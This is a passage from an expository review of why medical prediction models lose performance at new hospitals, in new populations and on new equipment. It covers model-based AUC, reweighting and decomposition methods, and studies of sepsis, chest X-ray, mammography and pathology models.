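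The experiment shows that even when the average correlation is high, there can be a sizable group of X-rays on which models with better internal performance do worse. Random subsets never showed this pattern. It is less clear how a hospital can act on this, because the search uses labels to pick individual X-rays and produces no rule for recognizing similar patients in future. The selected patients differed only slightly from the rest in sex, race and some diagnoses. For example, one category of pleural abnormality had a prevalence of 68% in a selected subset and 61% overall. A hospital comparing two models would do better to choose its groups in advance, such as patients with and without a chest drain, and make sure that each has enough cases.

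## When performance falls, is the cause the model or the patients?

As in the earlier diabetes clinic example, a model's AUC can fall at a new hospital even if every risk it predicts there is correct, because sick and healthy patients are harder to tell apart when they are more alike. To interpret a generalization gap, researchers therefore need to know how much of it comes from the patients and how much from the model's errors, since retraining can correct only the errors.

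### Correct risks and a lower AUC

Suppose two hospitals each test a model on 200 patients, and its predictions are exactly right at both. Hospital A sees everyone with a certain complaint. At hospital B, family doctors have already sent the mildest cases home and the most obvious ones to a specialist, so its patients are more alike than hospital A's.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lower-risk patients | Risk 10%: 10 sick, 90 healthy | Risk 20%: 20 sick, 80 healthy |
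| 100 higher-risk patients | Risk 50%: 50 sick, 50 healthy | Risk 40%: 40 sick, 60 healthy |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Each hospital has 60 sick and 140 healthy patients, which makes 8,400 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. At hospital A, the sick patient has the higher predicted risk in 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs, and the two patients have the same risk in 3,400. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (4,500 + 1,700)/8,400, or 0.74. At hospital B, the sick patient has the higher risk in 3,200 pairs and the same risk in 4,000, which gives an AUC of 0.62. Both hospitals have 30% prevalence and perfect calibration, so the whole difference comes from the narrower spread of risks at hospital B.

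The AUC that a model would have in a given group if its predictions were right is its model-based c-statistic. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe how to calculate it. A computer takes each patient's predicted risk and draws an imaginary outcome with that probability, repeats this at least 100 times per patient, and calculates the AUC for the imaginary outcomes. The patients' real outcomes play no part. The result, AUC<sub>mb</sub>, divides the gap in two:

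$$\text{AUC}_{\text{int}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{ext}} = \underbrace{(\text{AUC}_{\text{int}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{mb}})}_{\text{patients}} + \underbrace{(\text{AUC}_{\text{mb}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{ext}})}_{\text{model}}$$

A model can also fit new patients poorly even when its AUC is unchanged. Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model with a single predictor. In one scenario, the new patients varied more (a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1), but the predictor's true weight was 2 instead of 3. These changes canceled out, since 1.5 × 2 = 1 × 3, and the AUC stayed at 0.92. The model-based AUC was 0.96, so the model should have done better among such varied patients.

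They also developed a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury and tested it on 14 other studies. Its AUC was 0.71 in the development data. These are three of the results, where "refitted" means that the team estimated new weights for the same predictors from that study's own patients:

| Study | Measured AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
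| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The measured AUCs in SLIN and HIT II are almost the same, but for different reasons. SLIN's patients were more alike, and the model did about as well as could be expected. HIT II's patients were more varied than the development patients, so the model should have reached an AUC of 0.77. New weights would have recovered about half of the shortfall. The rest suggests that the predictors were less informative in that study. In APOE, the predictors worked better than the model's weights implied.

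### The evidence from 104 cardiovascular models

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, applied this method to 104 published models, which they tested 158 times on patients from clinical trials. Trials have strict entry criteria, so their patients tend to be more alike than those in everyday practice. Clinical experts who did not know each model's original AUC also judged whether the patients used to develop it were closely related to the trial's patients. The table gives median AUCs.

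| | Development | Model-based | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Closely related patients | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Distantly related patients | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Published estimates differ on how much of the overall fall, from 0.76 to 0.64, was due to the patients. The models would have achieved 0.68 in the trials if their predictions had been right, so the patients account for the fall from 0.76 to 0.68, or two-thirds of the total, and the models account for the rest. Van Calster and colleagues put the patients' share at about a third, apparently because they attribute the difference between 0.68 and 0.64 to the patients. Gulati and colleagues themselves say about half. The medians needn't give the same answer as the individual tests, partly because some models had no published development AUC. A reasonable reading is that the patients accounted for between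 half and two-thirds of the fall.

The part of the performance drop due to the models was larger when the new patients were less closely related to the development patients. The median measured AUC was 0.02 below the median model-based AUC for closely related patients and 0.06 below it for distantly related ones. Some of this shortfall may be unrelated to the change in patients, because an overfitted model would also have done worse on new patients from its own hospital.

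Doctors at the new hospital will get a model's low AUC even when the patients explain it, so Gulati and colleagues also calculated each model's net benefit, which credits a model for the sick patients it flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. They called a model harmful if it did worse than treating everyone or treating no one. In 120 of 132 tests, the model was harmful at some threshold between half and twice the average risk. Adjusting the intercept reduced this to 97 tests, and adjusting the slope as well reduced it to 70. They apparently adjusted and tested the models on the same patients, so the improvement is somewhat overstated. "Harmful at some threshold" is also a strict standard, since only ten models were harmful at a threshold equal to the average risk.

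### Can a computer tell the two groups apart?

The model-based c-statistic shows how the spread of predicted risks affects the AUC, but not how the patients differ. Debray and colleagues propose a fuller, three-step comparison.

1. Measure how similar the two groups are.
2. Measure the model's AUC and calibration in the new group.
3. Interpret the performance in light of the similarity, and decide whether the model needs a new intercept, rescaled predictions or new weights.

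A membership model is one way to measure how similar the new patients are to the development group. It is a logistic regression that predicts which group a patient comes from, using the original model's predictors and the outcome. An AUC near 0.5 means the groups are practically indistinguishable on those variables, and a high AUC means they differ.

The other way is to compare the linear predictor, which is the logit of each patient's predicted risk. If its standard deviation is larger in the new group, the patients are more varied and the AUC should rise. If its mean is lower, the model predicts that fewer of them have the disease.

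The table applies this to their deep vein thrombosis (DVT) model. The mean linear predictors are calculated from the published weights and patient characteristics.

| | Development | Primary care group 1 | Primary care group 2 | Secondary care group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with DVT | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of the membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mean linear predictor | −1.75 | −1.72 | −2.67 | −2.41 |
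| AUC of the DVT model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Primary care group 1 closely resembled the development group, including in the spread of its linear predictor (standard deviations of 1.45 and 1.47). The model still overestimated risk there, as the actual odds of a clot were about 0.6 times the predicted odds. The recorded predictors can't explain this because they were similar in both groups. Changing the model's intercept would correct the overestimate.

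In the other two groups, the linear predictor varied more, so the rise in AUC to 0.82 and 0.85 was expected and doesn't show that the model had become better at recognizing clots. The secondary care group is the most puzzling, because its patients had lower predicted risks than the development patients, but slightly more of them had clots. Their odds of a clot were about 1.9 times the prediction. Debray and colleagues suggest that the model lacks some important predictors. Perhaps family doctors had referred patients who worried them for reasons that the eight predictors don't record.

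A membership model needs individual records from both groups, which researchers testing someone else's model often can't get. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor. The membership AUC also doesn't measure how much a difference between the groups affects the DVT model's performance. For example, nobody in primary care group 2 used oral contraceptives, compared with 10% of the development group. This difference helps a membership model separate the groups even if it hardly affects the DVT model's performance.

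This weakness is severe with images. Zech and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. A membership model that used the pixels would therefore have an AUC of nearly 1 for those two hospitals. The AUC would probably stay that high even if the same patients had visited both, because markers and image processing would still differ. A membership model is more informative when it uses clinical facts, such as age, severity and the reason for the X-ray. Researchers can also compare the spread of the network's logits, although a new scanner can change that too.

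### Reweighting the external patients

Another approach is to ask how the model would have performed if the external patients had resembled the development patients. Each external patient with features *x* gets a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dev}}(x)}{p_{\text{ext}}(x)} = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{ext}}}{n_{\text{dev}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>dev</sub> and *p*<sub>ext</sub> are the frequencies of such patients in the two groups, *n*<sub>dev</sub> and *n*<sub>ext</sub> are the group sizes, and π(*x*) is the probability, estimated by a membership model, that such a patient comes from the development group. For this purpose, the membership model must not use the outcome as a predictor. Patients who are rarer in the external group than in the development group count for more, and the others count for less.

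Suppose a model makes the following errors at its development hospital and at an external one:

| | Share of development patients | Share of external patients | Error rate, development | Error rate, external | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 7% | 2.5 |
| 65 and over | 50% | 80% | 15% | 18% | 0.625 |
| All | | | 10% | 15.8% | |

With the weights, the two age groups count equally, so the external error rate becomes (7% + 18%)/2 = 12.5%. Matching the ages removes 3.3 percentage points of the 5.8-point rise and leaves 2.5. For the AUC, the analyst can weight each pair of patients by the product of their individual weights. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose standardizing the AUC to separate the effects of the patients from those of the model.

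Reweighting works only if the groups overlap. If the external hospital had no patients under 65, reweighting could not estimate how the model would perform on them. If it had ten among 1,000, each would get a weight of 50, and those ten patients would determine half the result. Even in the example above, the weighted estimate from 1,000 external patients is only about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted patients. Reweighting images by their pixels fails almost completely, because hardly any image from one hospital looks as if it came from the other.

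### Dutch heart valve patients

Azizmalayeri and colleagues choose their analysis according to where the model will be used. If it will stay at the development hospitals, they reweight the external patients to resemble the development patients and check whether the model still works on familiar kinds of patients. They then measure how fast performance declines as patients become less familiar. If the external hospital will use the model, they first measure performance on its patients without reweighting, since that hospital has no reason to make its patients resemble another's. They then divide those patients into familiar and unfamiliar groups to find out where the errors occur.

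One team measures how unfamiliar a patient is using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the original. They train it only on development patients, so it reconstructs unusual patients poorly, and a larger error indicates a more unusual patient. An autoencoder can learn more complicated patterns than a logistic membership model, which can draw only a straight boundary between two groups. Developers can also share the autoencoder without sharing patient records. There is no natural cutoff for "unfamiliar", so the team chose the 90th percentile of the development patients' errors, which makes one development patient in ten unfamiliar by definition.

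They tested this on 10,693 patients from the five largest hospitals in a Dutch registry of catheter-based heart valve replacements. A logistic regression model predicted death within 30 days, which happened to 3.3% of patients. They trained the model on four hospitals at a time and tested it on the fifth. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

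| Hospital left out | Patients | Deaths within 30 days | Gap between internal and external results | After reweighting | Unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,672 | 2.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Many |
| 2 | 2,203 | 3.2% | No clear gap | – | Few |
| 3 | 2,141 | 3.8% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Few |
| 4 | 2,005 | 3.9% | Yes | Smaller or gone | Many |
| 5 | 1,672 | 2.7% | Yes | Remained | Many |

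Hospital 4 shows how the conclusion depends on where the model will be used. The model's error rose gradually as patients became less familiar, then jumped among the least familiar tenth. The other four hospitals could use the model if software flagged such patients. At hospital 4, these patients are a substantial part of the population, so the model would need adapting first. Hospital 4's patients differed in recorded ways; for example, 64.6% had class 3 heart failure symptoms, compared with 33.5% to 51.5% elsewhere.

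At hospital 5, the gap remained after reweighting. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients there had a lower risk than patients with the same recorded features at the other hospitals, because the death rate at hospital 5 was still only 2.8% after reweighting, against 3.4% at the others. This explanation is uncertain because the difference in death rates could be due to chance. A rate of 2.7% among 1,672 patients is about 45 deaths, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9% to 3.5%.

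The Brier score also makes the results harder to interpret when deaths are rare. A model that gives every patient the average risk *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.027 when 2.8% die and 0.090 when 10% die. Unfamiliar patients may therefore have worse scores only because more of them die. The death rate is probably not the whole explanation, because results were worse for unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals and the AUCs also differed between the groups.

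### Splitting the drop into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a rise in errors between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and outcome. They compare the two sites on a shared distribution *S*, which gives the most weight to kinds of patients who are common at both. If *R<sub>P</sub>*(*x*) and *R<sub>Q</sub>*(*x*) are the average errors for patients with features *x* at the development and external sites, then

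$$\begin{aligned}
E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] ={}& \big(E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]\big) \\
&+ E_S[R_Q - R_P] \\
&+ \big(E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the effect of having more patients of the difficult kinds that were familiar from training. The middle line is the effect of a change in the relation between patients' features and the model's errors. The bottom line is the effect of having patients of kinds that were rare or absent in training.

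To estimate *S*, the team trains a classifier to tell the sites apart and gives the most weight to patients whose site it can't predict confidently. In the example with two age groups, the three parts are 1.8, 2.7 and 1.3 percentage points, which add up to the rise of 5.8. Reweighting to the development ages put the changed relation at 2.5 points, while using the external hospital's ages would put it at 2.8. Because the split depends on which mix of patients the analyst uses for the comparison, small differences between the parts mean little.

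Cai and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the cause. They trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census records, leaving out education, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between the inputs and employment, and about 2 to changed inputs. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. When they instead trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, the method attributed 17.2 points to kinds of people missing from the training data and almost nothing to a changed relation.

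For satellite images, they compared the network's internal features instead of pixels. An ordinary network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, all of it attributed to changed features. A network trained to make the features from the two periods hard to tell apart lost 7.0 points, 5.3 of them attributed to a changed relation between features and labels. This training therefore reduced the total loss by only 0.4 points, but changed the source of most of it.

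None of these experiments used medical data. The method also needs labeled cases from both sites, and it applies only to error measures that can be averaged over individual patients, which excludes the AUC. Like reweighting, it fails without overlap. A hospital could avoid this problem for X-rays by comparing patients on clinical facts, but then a new scanner or a shortcut that no longer works would also count as a changed relation.

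### Different causes, identical data

When patients with the same recorded features have a different risk at the new hospital, these methods attribute it to a changed relation. But the disease may behave exactly as before. If *U* is a feature that nobody recorded, such as severity, then

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_u P(Y \mid X, U=u)\,P(U=u \mid X)$$

The risk of disease among patients with the same record can change just because more of them have severe symptoms at the new hospital. Suppose the risk is 10% for those with mild symptoms and 40% for those with severe symptoms. If a third of these patients have severe symptoms at the development hospital, their overall risk is 20%. If half do at the new hospital, it is 25%.

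A looser labeling rule could produce the same figure. If the actual risk is still 20% but staff also label one in 16 healthy patients as sick, 25% will have a positive label. Developers can't tell from the records alone which explanation is correct, and the right response depends on the answer. In the first case, they should add severity to the model. In the second, the model's predictions were right and the labels need correcting.

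Van Amsterdam describes a related problem where a hidden factor causes both the predictor and the disease. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the share of smokers differs between two hospitals, the cancer risk of people with yellow fingers can differ too, even if smoking is equally dangerous at both.

Measurement faults can also look like a change in the patients. Wan and colleagues point out that the distribution of the predictors or outcomes alone isn't enough to tell whether measurement error or bias caused a shift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, address this for models already in use, where the true outcomes often arrive late or never. They reproduce the observed population change and data faults in older data with known outcomes, then estimate the model's current performance and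 how much repairing the faults would help. In experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates, but the analyst still has to know which of them changed.

Hospitals can often collect the missing information by having the same radiologists relabel a sample of images from both hospitals under one rule, and by having staff record severity for a few hundred patients. If the performance gap shrinks after relabeling, the labels were at least partly responsible. The mix of patients was at least partly responsible if the gap shrinks when the analyst compares patients of equal severity.

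## How much performance do models lose at new hospitals, in new populations and on new equipment?

Most medical models lose some performance at a new hospital. In reviews of imaging models, the typical loss is around 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual results range from small gains to near-total failure. Losses can be larger with new patient groups or new machines. Some of the worst failures came from a threshold that didn't suit the new images.

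### Reviews of imaging models

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external results of 86 published algorithms. In the external test, 70 (81%) did worse, 42 lost at least 0.05 and 21 lost at least 0.10. Chance would make about half of the algorithms look worse even if their true performance had not changed, so the 81% is less striking than it seems. The 21 large losses are harder to attribute to chance, at least where the test sets were reasonably large.

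The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019 and gives a similar average. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance was on average 6% lower in external tests, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

A small difference in average AUC can also hide a larger difference in sensitivity. The 2022 meta-analysis *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* reported a pooled AUC of 0.93 in internal tests and 0.90 in external ones. Sensitivity was 89% in internal tests and 83% in external ones, while specificity was similar (83% and 85%). At those rates, the models would miss 17 cancers in 100 in external tests, compared with 11 in internal tests. This comparison is rough because 15 studies supplied the internal results and only eight supplied the external ones, so the results partly describe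 different models.

In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that recognize which standard view of the fetus an image shows, such as the head or the thigh bone. Only 27 of the studies (35%) included a test at a center that had supplied no training data. In those tests, accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points (interquartile range 3.1 to 11.8). The models' pooled accuracy was 93%, so a typical loss would nearly double the number of errors, from 7 to about 13 per 100 images.

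Calibration also worsened. Nineteen studies reported it, mostly as the expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The median error was 0.08 on internal data and 0.17 on images that came from another manufacturer's machine or another stage of pregnancy, or had artificial noise added. A doctor who uses the model's confidence to decide which images to recheck would therefore get worse guidance on the kinds of images where mistakes are more common.

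### Sepsis and intensive care

Epic, whose medical record software many US hospitals use, built a model that scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

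Part of that loss may come from the labels, because Epic and the Michigan team defined the onset of sepsis differently. In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopted a more common definition and begun to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Epic thus moved from selling a finished model toward what an earlier section called a recipe, so a good result for the later version at one hospital is evidence about the recipe.

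Researchers can study intensive care more systematically because several large databases of patient records are open to them. In *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites*, Moor and colleagues (2023) trained sepsis models on databases from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The average AUC fell from 0.846 in internal tests to 0.761 in external ones. In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models in the ICU*, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) tested models that predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. Some models lost as much as 0.20 in AUC at new hospitals, but training on more than one database reduced the losses.

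Hospitals differ in whom they enroll, as Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *DISCERN*. A memory clinic may see old patients with dementia and younger healthy volunteers, so age predicts dementia far better there than elsewhere. The paper illustrates the danger of relying on such a predictor with an invented disease and a background factor that match in 90% of patients at one site and 10% at another. A rule that uses only the background factor is wrong for 10% of patients at the first site and 90% at the second. In the same example, a laboratory value rises with both the disease and the background factor, and a rule that subtracts the background factor's contribution from this value is wrong for about 2% of patients at both sites.

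Their method tries to learn such a subtraction without anyone naming the background factor. They tested it on predicting death, moving models between eICU, a database covering many US hospitals, and MIMIC-IV, a database from one hospital in Boston. The external AUC was 0.036 higher than with ordinary training in one direction and 0.035 higher in the other. These gains are useful but small compared with the losses that Rockenschaub and colleagues found, and Zhu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory.

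Health-record models don't always perform badly at new hospitals. In a fairly strict test, the COVID-19 models of Yang and colleagues kept most of their ability to rank patients. Each of the four English hospital groups standardized its own laboratory values and filled in its own missing data, without using any settings from the group that had trained the model. In Oxford, imported models had an average AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.878 for a local model. In Birmingham, the figures were 0.860 and 0.893.

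The thresholds transferred much less well. The imported models were intended to have a sensitivity of 85%, but reached only 76% in Oxford and 71% in Birmingham. Choosing a new threshold on local data raised sensitivity in Birmingham to 88%. A model trained on data from several of the groups had no better AUC than the imported single-group models, so pooling did not help here as it had in intensive care.

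### A second test at the same hospital

Some of the performance a model loses in an external test might also have been lost on later patients at its original hospital. Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, tested a University of Chicago model on two sets of patients from the hospital that had supplied its COVID-19 training data. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original test set of 1,972 patients and 0.67 on a later set of 5,893 patients, which was prepared in the same way.

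Neither new variants of the virus nor vaccination explains the drop, even though the later collection ran until January 2022. The AUC was 0.66 when the team kept only patients from the original months, and 0.67 when they kept only unvaccinated patients. The severity of the disease on the X-rays did not differ significantly between the two collections, and differences in age and sex did not fully explain the drop.

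Shenouda and colleagues suspect overfitting. Overfitting to the training patients can't fully explain the loss, because the original test patients were also new to the model. The model may have adapted to some peculiarity in how the first dataset was assembled. The developers had also found that cropping the images to the lungs improved results on the original dataset, and choices like this can make results on one test set better than results on the next. The loss of 0.09 within one hospital is larger than the typical loss between hospitals, so a loss at a new hospital can't safely be attributed to the change of hospital alone.

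### Fairness corrections at other hospitals

A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* led by Yuzhe Yang and Haoran Zhang examined whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair at others. According to Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the researchers trained models on X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect fluid in the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. Most of the models had fairness gaps, meaning their accuracy differed between men and women or between Black and white patients. The gaps were largest in the models best at predicting a patient's race, sex or age from the image, which suggests that the models were using these traits as shortcuts.

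The team tried two corrections. One trains the model to improve on the group where it performs worst, and the other forces it to discard information about race, sex or age. Both reduced fairness gaps fairly well on unseen patients from the same Boston hospital. On five datasets from other hospitals, overall accuracy stayed high, but some of the corrected models again had large fairness gaps. Models that discarded the information did slightly better than the others.

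These models therefore generalize in accuracy but not in fairness. One plausible reason is that the first correction balances errors for one hospital's patients and labels. If older women at the next hospital are sicker, or radiologists there record fluid differently, the same scores can produce unequal errors again. Discarding demographic information doesn't prevent this, because the groups may still differ in how the disease looks or how often it occurs.

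### From adults to children

Children are a harder test because their anatomy, their diseases and how those diseases look on an X-ray differ from adults'. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight networks on adult chest X-rays and tested them on 3,000 adult X-rays and a separate collection from children. The networks had to recognize five categories: pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumor, other diseases and no finding.

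Six of the eight were foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad collections of data so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. Inácio and colleagues adapted each network in three ways. They trained only a simple classifier on top of it, retrained its last part, or retrained all of it. These are average AUCs for five of the networks, on adults and then on children:

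| Network | Pretrained on | Classifier only | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Everyday photographs | 0.78 → 0.56 | 0.88 → 0.66 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday photographs | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.85 → 0.71 |
| BioViL-T | X-rays with reports | 0.81 → 0.39 | 0.88 → 0.68 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images with text | 0.92 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| RAD-DINO | X-rays alone | 0.92 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.79 |

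Every network lost more than 0.10, however the team adapted it. BioViL-T scored 0.39, which is worse than guessing, so what its classifier had learned from adults tended to produce wrong predictions in children.

How much of this is due to age is uncertain, because the two collections also differ in other ways. In the adult training data, a disease counted as present if any of three radiologists reported it, while each child's X-ray had a single reader. Many childhood diagnoses had no adult equivalent, so the team left them out of the five categories. Some of the remaining diseases were rare in the children, and the average weights all five categories equally, so a few patients can shift it noticeably.

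Older studies that Inácio and colleagues cite found smaller losses on narrower tasks. One pneumonia network's AUC fell from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children. In another study, a network trained on adults had an AUC of 0.893 in children, and adapting it with unlabeled X-rays of children raised this to 0.963. This is encouraging for hospitals because unlabeled images are far easier to collect than labeled ones.

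### New scanners and new software

The clearest example of a failure caused by equipment comes from eye care. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw et al., 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently a patient needs a specialist. One network outlines the tissues in the scan, and a second makes the recommendation from that outline alone.

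The system made wrong recommendations for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned with the type of machine used in training, and for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine. The team then retrained only the first network, which identifies tissues, using scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. Evidently, the first network had failed to recognize tissues that looked different on the new machine, while what the second network had learned about disease was still valid. The source of the errors would have been much harder to find in an ordinary network that goes straight from image to answer.

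Updating the software on imaging equipment can change a model's performance. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries et al., 2023) tested a commercial AI product on records from a British screening program with 55,916 participants. With the threshold set in advance, the product would have called back 48% of women for further tests. A threshold chosen on local data reduced this to 13%, still well above the program's actual rate of 5%. When the program upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the product's callback rate roughly tripled, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the product would have called back 91% of the women whose cancers the program had found.

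Changing the threshold can't repair a model that has lost its ability to rank patients. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that ability, again in breast screening, by testing how many screening examinations a model could dismiss without a radiologist's review while keeping 98% or 95% of the cancers for review. One dataset came from the United States and Australia, and the other from Newfoundland in Canada.

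| Trained on | Tested on | Dismissed, keeping 98% of cancers | Dismissed, keeping 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Australia | US and Australia | 14.3% | 19.7% |
| US and Australia | Newfoundland | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Newfoundland | Newfoundland | 19.7% | 21.7% |

The imported model lost almost no performance by the usual definition, which compares the top two rows. But at the stricter setting, a model trained in Newfoundland could dismiss about 50% more examinations than the imported one. The Newfoundland examinations seem to have been easier to dismiss, which hid much of the performance lost by using an imported model. The figures at the stricter setting also depend on the scores of a few unusual cases, because Newfoundland had 149 examinations with cancer and keeping 98% of them allows only two misses.

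Equipment makes little difference when the model was trained on images from it. The Chicago COVID-19 model, which was trained on X-rays from both portable and fixed machines, had an AUC of 0.68 on portable X-rays and 0.69 on fixed ones. In the fetal ultrasound review, pooled accuracy was 0.95 in datasets from a single manufacturer and 0.90 in those from several. The two figures come from different studies, so the difference may also reflect harder images or different patients.

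Some models also perform well on unfamiliar machines. *Enabling Ultra-Fast Cardiovascular Imaging Across Heterogeneous Clinical Environments* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes CardioMM, a model that reconstructs full heart MRI images from scans that record only a fraction of the usual data, which makes scanning up to 24 times faster. Wang and colleagues trained it on data from eight centers and tested it on data from five others. They report strong performance at the unseen centers without further training, and on scanners from 0.55 to 5 tesla.

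CardioMM's task probably helps it generalize, because the model repeatedly compares its image with the raw measurements from each new scan and corrects any disagreement. A pneumonia detector can't correct its score this way, because a new X-ray contains nothing to check the score against.

### Pathology models and the medical center

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue before examining them, and laboratories use different stains and scanners. Foundation models for pathology turn small patches of the scanned images into features, which other developers use to build classifiers for particular diseases. If the features mostly reflect which laboratory produced the image, every classifier built on them has the same problem.

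de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this with 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five centers. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated a robustness index:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbors with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbors from the same center}}$$

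A value above 1 means that similarity depends more on the cancer than on the center. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of Phikon, the older model it was meant to improve on. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the center 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

A model can contain information about which center a patch came from without using it, so De Jong and colleagues also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbors. When it chose the wrong type, they checked where the misleading neighbors came from. If the center didn't matter, one in five would have come from the patch's own center. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbors came from the same center more than 95% of the time. This links the center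 to actual mistakes, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the classifier would lose at a sixth center.

Later tests used a revised index that runs from 0 to 1. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 models, and models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardizing the stain colors and correcting the features for each center did not eliminate the drop in performance between centers, even when the team did both.

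Retraining the models themselves has worked better, at least by this index. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten models to be less sensitive to stains and scanners, which raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. They also tested Phikon-v2 on lymph node images from five Dutch centers not used in the retraining. Before retraining, when a program grouped the images by their features, the groups partly matched the centers and were unrelated to cancer. After retraining, the groups largely matched cancer and no longer matched the centers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains for every model it covers, many of which reached about 0.9.

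Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company Waiv, also report a 43% improvement in performance across three collections of tasks, but this figure is based on how the models rank relative to one another. The underlying scores changed much less. The average score on one collection of 63 tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Encouragingly, making the models more robust didn't reduce their average performance. But the index measures how features are arranged, so a hospital would still want to know how many diagnoses change when the slides come from its own laboratory.

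### Have large pretrained models narrowed the gap?

For chest X-rays, pretraining on medical images seems to help, but the loss remains large. The cleanest comparison in the study of children is between RAD-DINO and DINOv2, which have the same design and size, but only RAD-DINO was pretrained on medical images. When the team trained only a classifier on top of each network, AUC was 0.13 lower in children than in adults for RAD-DINO and 0.26 lower for DINOv2. After the team retrained both networks completely, the drop was about 0.14 for each. RAD-DINO still performed clearly better in children, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.71, because its AUC in adults was higher.

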